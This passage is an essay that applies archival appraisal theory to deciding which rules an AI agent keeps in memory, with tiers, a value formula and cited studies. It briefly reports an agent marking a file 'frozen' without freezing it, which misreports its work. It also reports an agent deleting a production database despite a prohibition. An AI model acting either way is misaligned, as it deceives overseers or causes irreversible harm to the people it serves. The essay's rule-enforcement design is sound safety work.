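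The check shows where the words came from, but not whether the model understood them. A paraphrase that no longer makes clear who must confirm a deletion would pass, because the cited words exist. The software also can't detect a rule the model never entered. Storing the user's exact words in each entry would help with the first problem, and comparing the list with one made by a separate extractor would help with the second.

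The team has a good reason to have software do the check. In one project, the software would not freeze a document, so the model saved it again with a label marking it as frozen. *Research-Native by Construction* describes the system without measuring its performance against other systems, so it isn't known how many bad entries the check stops in practice.

### Reappraisal

Archivists also disagree about whether a decision to keep a record should be final. Leonard Rapport of the US National Archives argued in *No Grandfather Clause* (1981) that it shouldn't. A grandfather clause exempts existing cases from a new rule, and Rapport thought records already in an archive should have no such exemption. He argued that archivists should periodically ask whether they would accept the same records today, and dispose of those they wouldn't.

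*In the Valley of Decision* (Rapport, 1985) later gave the example of federal agencies that were producing hundreds of thousands of case files a year from regulatory proceedings. Some agencies sent files on important cases to the National Archives under selection schemes up to forty years old, and researchers seldom used those files.

In *Invitation to a Bonfire* (1984), a reply to Rapport's original proposal, Karen Benedict opposed making reappraisal a routine way to manage collections and thought low use a poor reason to destroy records. Booms's argument for a constant standard also counts against routine reappraisal, because an archive that reviews its holdings every generation will end up with only what every generation happened to value.

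An agent could reach that point within days, because its harness can review the rules at every compaction. Suppose each review has a 2% chance of removing a particular valid rule. After 50 reviews, the chance that the rule is gone is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody restores the rule.

A forgotten rule can at least be restored if the harness moves entries to slower storage instead of destroying them. AFS does this with the results of tool calls. It writes every result to a log word for word, and when it needs space in the context, it replaces the working copy with a short placeholder. It never removes a result it can't recover.

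A harness can move a recoverable fact out of the context with almost no harm, but moving a rule that is still in force can be almost as bad as destroying it. The harness should move such a rule only if software will consult it when it applies, for example by searching the stored rules before every deletion or payment. Otherwise, the log mainly helps people find out afterwards what went wrong.

Destruction is sometimes still the right choice. A transcript may contain passwords or a customer's medical details, and keeping them indefinitely is risky. The operator can delete this sensitive information and keep the rule.

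The harness can safely move recoverable facts on its own, but only someone with authority over a rule should decide to end it. AFS follows a similar principle for its practical lessons. Its software proposes retiring a lesson if the tool it concerns no longer exists, if the lesson hasn't applied to anything, or if it contradicts another lesson. A person then has to confirm the retirement.

People may not get round to deciding, though. The IdeaHorizon Team also reports on a design in which proposed memories waited in a queue for a curator. Of 800 proposals, 47% never got a decision, and nobody retired an entry in any of the 24 projects.

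Users who do answer may approve requests without reading them, much as the National Archives approved the FBI's requests without seeing the files. When an agent asks to retire a rule, it should therefore quote the user's original words and explain what it could do without the rule. "On 3 March you wrote 'delete nothing until I confirm'. May I now delete mail without asking you?" is much harder to approve by accident than "Retire 6 outdated entries?"

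## Priority tiers under a fixed memory budget

If only people can retire rules, an agent's rules will tend to accumulate while its memory budget stays the same. Eventually somebody has to choose among rules that are all still in force. Archivists face a similar choice when they have more records worth keeping than space to store them, and since the 1980s some have tried to weigh the value of records openly against the cost of keeping them.

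### Two archival precedents

Boles and Young (1985), in *Exploring the Black Box*, compared appraisal to a black box from which archivists pull a decision without fully explaining it. They also found Schellenberg's two kinds of value too narrow. Evidence about an organisation is information on one topic among many, they argued, and an archive that mainly documents other subjects needn't put it first. Their own model has three parts:

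1. The value of the information depends on who created the records and why, what they contain, whether other sources contain it too, and who is likely to use it.
2. The costs of keeping the records are storage, processing (sorting and describing them), conservation, and reference, which is mostly the time staff spend helping readers find things.
3. The implications of the decision include offending a donor or a powerful official, and setting a precedent for later cases.

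Each archive decides for itself how much each part counts.

Their example is 92 linear feet of letters from the dean's office at the University of Michigan's medical school, dating from 1915 to 1959. The letters showed how the school made policy. They also described medicine in small towns, because doctors selling a practice and towns looking for a doctor both wrote to the dean. But between half and two-thirds of the series consisted of routine papers, such as requests for catalogues and notices of staff holidays. Storage was no particular problem, but reference would have been expensive, because anyone looking for a letter on policy would have had to go through the series almost item by item. The archive had graduate students remove the routine papers one at a time, which was also costly but made the rest usable. Boles and Young developed the model after this appraisal, so the example illustrates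 the model but doesn't test it.

Similarly, a short, trivial rule takes up little space in an agent's context, but it can make the important rules around it harder for the model to use.

The Minnesota Historical Society had two curators to acquire private papers of every kind, in a state with about 120,000 business establishments. In the 1990s Mark Greene and Todd Daniels-Howell developed what became known as the Minnesota Method. As Greene describes it, the staff sorted businesses into 18 sectors. They ranked the sectors in four tiers by economic impact, the documentation that already existed, how closely people identified the industry with Minnesota, and how far it was unique to the state. The staff also defined five levels of documentation.

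| Level | What the society keeps |
|---|---|
| A | Thorough records of the company's internal and public life, including letters, memoranda and the founding family's papers |
| B | Records of both, but mostly from the board and chief executive |
| C | Board minutes, annual reports, catalogues and summary records of how the company worked |
| D | Annual reports, some product information and a company history |
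| Do Not Collect | Nothing |

A small company in a top sector, such as medical technology, can get fuller documentation than a larger one in a low sector. Greene also warns that an archive that takes 100 cubic feet of records from the state's first video store can't use that space for a social service agency. He admits that the reasons for defining and applying the levels were the weakest part of the method. According to the Society of American Archivists, the method assumes that "all archival appraisal is local and subjective", and archives that use it should update their priorities every three to seven years.

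Two features of the method seem useful for agents. The society ranked the sectors before any company offered its papers, which made it harder for one attractive offer to distort the ranking. It also had options in between keeping everything and keeping nothing. An agent can likewise keep a rule's exact words, a short version, or only a note of where to find it.

### Tests of bounded agent memory

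This kind of trade-off is known in information theory as a rate–distortion problem, in which one has limited space to describe something (the rate) and tries to lose as little as possible (the distortion). For compaction, the rate is the number of tokens and the distortion is whatever the agent does worse afterwards. Which compaction is best depends on how developers measure "worse". If they count only finished tasks, the best compaction might drop every prohibition.

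*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes TraceRetain, which scores stored entries on features such as age, frequency of use and past success, and removes the lowest-scoring ones when the store is full. In tests on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text simulation, agents with some form of memory solved 47 to 49 of 50 new tasks, compared with 39 for agents without one. The choice of which entries to drop from a size-limited memory made no clear difference until the researchers made three-quarters of the new entries useless. The share of relevant entries among the five an agent retrieved then fell from 15.8% to 3.8% for a memory that dropped its oldest entries first, and from 20.2% to 12.4% for one with no size limit. With a tuned version of TraceRetain, it barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%. More storage is therefore not a complete remedy, because an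 agent can fail to find a good entry among many bad ones.

Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, compared six ways of forgetting at five memory budgets in 300 simulated runs. The methods included dropping the oldest entries, the least recently used entries or random entries, and replacing groups of entries with summaries. A hybrid method did best, with a composite score of about 0.911 for coherence, completed goals, social recall, privacy and cost. The memory system, MaRS, records each entry's source and sensitivity. It sorts entries into events, facts, social relations and tasks, but has no category for constraints. The composite score doesn't measure constraints separately either, so the hybrid could have come first even if it lost some of them.

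*Learning What to Remember* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) found a flaw in how researchers often test forgetting. The memory system uses the question to choose which messages to keep, so the test measures retrieval instead. The paper used 479 chat histories of about 500 messages each. Each history came with a question, and the messages needed to answer it were marked. The system could keep 30% of the messages. When it ranked them by similarity to the question, it kept 97.9% of the marked ones. But an agent has to forget things before anyone asks the question. When the system ranked messages by similarity to the session's topic, which it could know at that point, it kept 28.6% of the marked messages, slightly fewer than a random choice would.

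Chen and Cheng then combined four signals and used an optimiser to set the weights. This kept 77.0% of the marked messages, compared with 65.7% for equal weights and 36.8% for keeping the most recent messages. The optimiser gave the most weight to reliability, a simple score that ranks the user's statements above the model's, and no weight to the session's topic. The marked messages were mostly facts that somebody later asked about, so the 77.0% figure can't be used to estimate how many constraints such a system would keep. Still, the result is evidence against choosing what to keep by its relevance to the current work, and it suggests that who said something is a better guide. It also matters for tests of compaction, which will make a summariser look better than it is if researchers show it the request that will later lead the agent to break a rule.

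Another approach is to filter entries before they enter the store. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a store of 10 correct facts and 40 similar but unreliable ones, and the model answered 13.3% of questions correctly. When a filter based mainly on the reputation of each source admitted 12 to 14 of the 50 entries, the model answered every question correctly. The researchers had assigned good sources to the correct facts and poor sources to the others, which made them easy to separate. With material from Wikipedia, the gain was smaller, from 85.2% to 98.1%.

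Zahn and Chana's system moves rejected entries to an archive and links replaced entries to their successors. They consider admitting a bad entry worse than archiving a good one, because the system can restore the good one later. For constraints, the reverse is usually true, because the agent may break an archived ban before anyone restores it.

### How many rules a model can follow at once

At 70 tokens each, a hundred full entries would take up 7,000 tokens, a small part of most context windows. The number of rules a model can follow at once looks like a tighter limit, and pinned rules compete with a lot of other text. According to *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), the basic system prompt of Claude Opus 4.7 has 3,685 words. With a programming harness, project instructions, memories and tool descriptions, the total can exceed 15,000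 words, or more than 35,000 tokens, not counting any pinned rules.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. Most of the rules required or forbade a particular word, and a program checked every rule. The table shows how often an essay followed all its rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
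| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The models that scored zero may still have followed most of their rules. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, with independent failures, would follow all of them in 0.95^80, or 1.7%, of its essays. If failures are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's results correspond to following each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. The chance of breaking a given rule therefore rose roughly sixfold between 10 rules and 40. The effect of the longer list may be larger than this, because the added rules were easier than the first five.

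The limit is much lower for harder rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 rules at a time, including exact word counts and sentences of steadily increasing length. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Averaged over the models, the chance of following any one of *k* rules was close to 72% × 0.922^(*k* − 1). Failures were nearly independent, so leaving out rules that seem to clash would not have helped much. Asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference, and letting it correct its answer or try five times raised the limit by only one or two rules.

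Models obeyed a ban on a particular word 90% of the time overall, and compliance with that rule fell less than with any other as more rules were added. Compliance fell most for rules that required counting throughout the answer. Most of an agent's constraints are more like the word ban, because the agent has to recognise an act and refrain from it, without keeping a running total.

*ComplexIF* (2026) found a similar gap in multi-turn conversations. Models met only 37.5% of the constraints that a program could check, which were largely about form, but 90.6% of requirements such as staying within a scope or keeping a persona. Part of that gap may come from how compliance was checked. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites an earlier study with ten instructions at once, in which a judge model passed 65.7% of answers and a program passed 21.3%.

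All these tests are also harsher than an agent's normal situation in that every rule about an essay applies to that essay, whereas an agent with 40 constraints may need only two of them for its next action. *LIFT* (2026) comes closer to an agent's situation by giving models documents whose sections have different constraints. When the number per section was fixed, constraints elsewhere in the document only mildly affected the strongest models, but smaller models continued to get worse.

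These results don't give a single limit. Kutomanov measured 37 to 38 rules for GPT-4o mini at 95% accuracy, but that is an old model, and each rule only replaced one word with another. The strongest models of December 2026 may also follow more rules than the models Eliav and Vasileva tested. Keeping ten to twenty rules always in the context seems a reasonable starting point. Chen saw no violations with 16 pinned policies, and Claude Sonnet 5 still had a fair chance of following all the rules when given 20. It is better to split a longer list by function, so that the harness loads payment rules, for example, only when the agent is about to make a payment.

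### Four tiers

The tiers below combine Minnesota's idea of levels with the earlier tests of recoverability and harm. They are a proposal, and nobody has tested them on a working agent.

| Tier | What the agent keeps | Admission test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Always in context | The exact words, after every compaction | Someone with authority set the rule and it is still in force. The agent has the means to break it, nothing outside the model would stop it, and a violation could do serious harm that nobody can undo |
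| 2. In context if there is room | The exact words of a rule, or a short version of a fact | The agent would act differently without it and might not notice the gap, but people could repair or live with the result |
| 3. On disk with a pointer | The full text in a file and its location in the context | The agent would notice that it was missing, or software will fetch it when it applies |
| 4. Discarded | Nothing | Nobody would act differently without it, or keeping it is itself a risk |

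Whether a rule belongs in tier 1 depends on facts that a company can mostly look up, such as whether the agent has a delete command and whether there is a backup, not on how likely the rule is to matter. A fact that determines what a tier 1 rule forbids, such as which database is live, also belongs in tier 1. So does a record that a dangerous permission was withdrawn, as long as the agent could still come across the original permission.

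Tier 3 suits facts much better than constraints, which can go there only if software brings them back when they apply. Facts can also move up to tier 2, for example when the agent opens the same file every few minutes to check one figure.

An entry's tier depends on the agent's tools as well as on the rule. An agent that can only read mail doesn't need "delete nothing until I confirm" in tier 1. If somebody later gives it a delete command, the rule has to move to tier 1 before the agent can use it. The company should review the tiers whenever it changes the agent's tools or permissions, as well as when a rule expires.

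### Putting a value on an entry

Tier 2 needs a way to choose among entries, and it is worth seeing what happens if the harness applies the same method to everything. One simple measure is

value = *p* × *u* × *h*

Here *p* is the chance that the entry will matter before the next review of the list, *u* is how much more likely the agent is to go wrong in that case if the entry is missing, and *h* is the harm if it does. Their product is the expected harm the entry prevents. The entry uses *c* tokens of the memory budget.

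Suppose an office agent has seven entries and a budget of 60 tokens. The numbers are invented, except 0.5 and 0.06, which are roughly the increases in violations that Chen measured for organisation-specific rules and general safety norms, respectively. One unit of harm is the annoyance of a reply that is too long.

| Entry | *c* | *p* | *u* | *h* | Value | Value per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
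| A. Delete nothing until the user confirms | 12 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15.0 | 1.25 |
| B. Send no email outside the company | 15 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
| C. Never disclose customer ID numbers | 14 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 500 | 3.0 | 0.21 |
| D. Write in English only | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| E. Leave the merger file as it is | 30 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1000 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| F. Summary of a specification that is also on disk | 40 | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
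| G. Keep replies short | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

E is a legal hold. Its full wording is "Don't delete, move or edit anything in the merger file until Legal confirms in writing that the hold is over, even if someone else approves it."

Choosing the most valuable set of entries that fits a limit is called a knapsack problem. With seven entries there are only 128 possible sets, so a program can check them all. The best set is A, B, C, D and G, which takes 59 tokens and has a total value of 25.3. It leaves out E, the rule with by far the greatest harm, and keeps the rules about English and short replies.

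The reason is mostly E's length. D and G together are worth only 1.3, about half as much as E. But A, B and C leave 19 tokens, and E needs 30. To make room for it, the harness would have to drop C as well as D and G, losing 4.3 to gain 2.5.

The result also depends on *p* for E, the chance that somebody asks the agent to tidy up the merger file this week. No office could say whether that chance is one in 200 or one in 100. If *p* is 0.01 instead of 0.005, E is worth 5.0, and the best set becomes A, B and E, with a total of 26.0. The harness then drops C, which protects customers' ID numbers. The switch happens at about 0.0086.

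If the harness discards a rule and never restores it, *p* should be the chance that the agent will break the rule at any time in the rest of the job. Without E, that chance is 0.005 × 0.5, or 0.25%, between one review and the next. Over 50 reviews it is 1 − 0.9975^50, or about 12%. If only the first violation of each rule does harm, E is then worth about 118, compared with 130 for C, 100 for A and 60 for B, and the best set becomes A, C and E. A harness that recalculates value at each compaction, but counts only the risk up to the next one, will keep undervaluing rules that prevent rare disasters.

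A low *u* can also mean two different things. C has a low *u* because models trained to protect personal data usually do so without a reminder. But *u* is also low for a rule that the model disregards even when it is in the context. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports on an agent that helps people reflect on their lives. Instructions about countable things, such as the length of replies, changed the agent's behavior, but an instruction to ask gently challenging questions had almost no effect, and the agent challenged people only 1.2% of the time. Pinning such a rule wastes space and, unlike with C, leaves all of the harm it was meant to prevent. If an important rule has no effect in the context, somebody has to enforce it outside the model.

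### When tier 1 is too big

The admission test gives a different result from the formula. Assuming the agent has the necessary tools and nothing else would stop it, A, B, C and E all belong in tier 1, since nobody can restore a deleted file without a backup, take back an email or make a recipient forget an ID number. D and G go into tier 2 and F into tier 3. The four tier 1 rules need 71 tokens, but the budget is 60. The harness has three better options than silently dropping one of them.

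#### Shorten the rule

E could be shortened to "Don't delete, move or edit anything in the merger file until Legal releases it in writing", which takes about 18 tokens. The four rules then need 59 tokens and have a total value of 26.5, so they are also the best set by the formula. They would still beat the original selection even if the shorter wording prevented only a little over half as much harm as the original wording.

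The shortened wording is dangerous because it omits "even if someone else approves it". An agent that has just received the user's approval to clear out old folders may think that approval is enough, especially since rule A requires it to wait for the user's approval. The legal department should therefore approve the new wording, and the original should stay on disk. A summariser that shortens the sentence on its own during compaction produces the kind of paraphrase that pinning is meant to prevent.

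#### Enlarge the budget

Eleven more tokens would be enough for all four rules, and 29 more would also make room for D and G. Real context windows nearly always have room for this, so an operator who loses a serious rule for lack of a few dozen tokens has probably set the budget too low.

The main drawback of a larger tier 1 is that each added rule can make the others less effective. A, B and C together prevent 24.0 units of expected harm. Adding E prevents another 2.5, so it is worthwhile unless it weakens the other three by more than about 10%, which is unlikely for a fourth rule. In a list of 100 rules that together prevent 500 units, adding a rule like E would do more harm than good if it weakened the others by more than 0.5%. No published measurement is precise enough to rule out an effect that small, and Eliav's results suggest that added rules weaken the others even in much shorter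 lists.

#### Suspend the function

The third response is to take away the agent's ability to change the merger file, for example by making the folder read-only. The agent can then no longer break the rule, so E fails the test for tier 1 and can move to disk.

This works best for rules that rarely matter. If the chance that anyone will want the merger file changed before the next review is one in 200, blocking all changes to it will rarely interfere with the agent's work. Suspending all deletion to save the 12 tokens of rule A would be foolish, because this agent deletes mail every day.

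The block has to cover every tool that can change the folder, so file system permissions are safer than removing a delete button. The error message can also contain the rule. If the agent tries to edit the folder and receives "Read-only: legal hold, ask the legal department", the constraint returns to the context when it applies and takes up no space until then.

For E, suspension seems clearly the best of the three. It doesn't depend on the model's attention, and a model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* mentions an April 2026 case in which a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's production database, although its system prompt explicitly prohibited destructive operations. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given.

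Rule C is much harder to enforce this way. A program can block messages that contain anything formatted like an ID number, but the agent could write the digits in words or put them in a screenshot. A larger budget works better for rules like that. If none of the three responses is possible, the agent should stop the work that the rule governs and ask the user what to do.

### Will everyone claim tier 1?

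Once some rules have guaranteed places in memory, everybody will want one for their own rules. Archivists face a similar problem. Schellenberg (1956) wrote that "any scholar with a little intellectual ingenuity" could justify keeping almost every record ever produced. He wanted archivists to weigh such claims against the limited money and space.

The admission test helps with this because it is based on acts instead of importance. Suppose a marketing department wants "Always use the new logo" in tier 1. It would have to describe what the agent might do without the rule and why nobody could correct it. A brochure with the old logo is embarrassing, but the company can print another one, so the rule belongs in tier 2. A claim of importance from outside, such as an email headed "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION FOR AI ASSISTANTS", fails the first condition because its author has no authority over the agent.

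People can still exaggerate the harm, so tier 1 should also have a maximum number of rules, perhaps 15. Anyone adding a sixteenth would have to either name the rule it replaces or enforce the new one in software. This makes the trade-off visible, as Greene wanted archivists to do with shelf space. If the operator and the users both set rules, it probably makes sense to reserve some places for each, because an operator could otherwise fill the tier before the first user arrives. Departments also have a selfish reason to accept a limit, because overfilling the list makes their own rules less likely to be followed. In Eliav's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays when there were 10 rules and in 24% when there were 40.

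Some claims will succeed for political reasons anyway, and Boles and Young built this into their model. A university archive might keep every paper of a vice-president, whatever the cost, because it can't risk offending that office. Minnesota found a way to give in while keeping much less. Greene explains that level D let the society respond to pressure from its board about a company it would otherwise have ignored, by taking a few annual reports and a company history. A harness can do something similar by putting the chief executive's favourite rule in tier 2, with its exact wording on disk. But this is acceptable only for rules that really are minor, because leaving a serious constraint on disk where nothing ever consults it would amount to neglecting it.

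### Are the numbers only guesses?

Archivists have tried scoring records with numbers, and many disliked it. Boles and Young turned their model into 38 questions with numerical answers and let each archive weight the questions to suit its policies. Sink (1990), in *Appraisal*, describes how the New York Public Library tested the system in autumn 1987. After some argument, three supervisors gave high weights to continuing legal value and scarcity. They gave a low weight to conservation costs because the library had a well-equipped conservation division. Other staff then scored collections that included Truman Capote's papers. Most of them hated the system and doubted that the final score meant anything.

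Sink shared some of their doubts. One question gave frequently used records a negative score because fetching them takes staff time, which he found a strange way to measure value. But he thought the test had forced archivists to examine judgements they usually put down to common sense. He mainly regretted that the supervisors had settled the weights without the rest of the staff. A debate about the weights would have shown where people in the same department disagreed and helped train the newer staff.

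A company could use *p*, *u* and *h* in the same way. If the office manager gives a leaked ID number a harm of 50 and the data protection officer gives it 5,000, they have found a disagreement to settle before the agent handles any customer files. Schellenberg took a similar middle position. He thought appraisal standards could never be exact, but he insisted that archivists should base their decisions on analysis rather than intuition.

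Some of these numbers are more uncertain than others. Software can count *c* exactly. A company can estimate *u* by running its own agent with and without the rule, as Chen did, though it will need many runs to detect a small difference. It can roughly estimate *p* for common acts from logs of how often the agent sends or deletes things, but logs are little help with events that have never happened. Nobody can measure *h*, because it depends on how much people care about different kinds of harm.

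Rough guesses are good enough for most entries in the example. Halving or doubling any one entry's value changes the best set only when E's value doubles. Even then, A and B stay in the set and F stays out. A company can therefore use the formula with some confidence to sort the entries in tier 2, where a mistake is tolerable.

E is the exception because it combines a very small chance with a very large harm, and people are worst at estimating small chances. More careful arithmetic won't help much with such an entry. The company will probably never know whether its *p* is 0.005 or 0.01, but an administrator can check in a minute whether the agent has permission to change the merger file.
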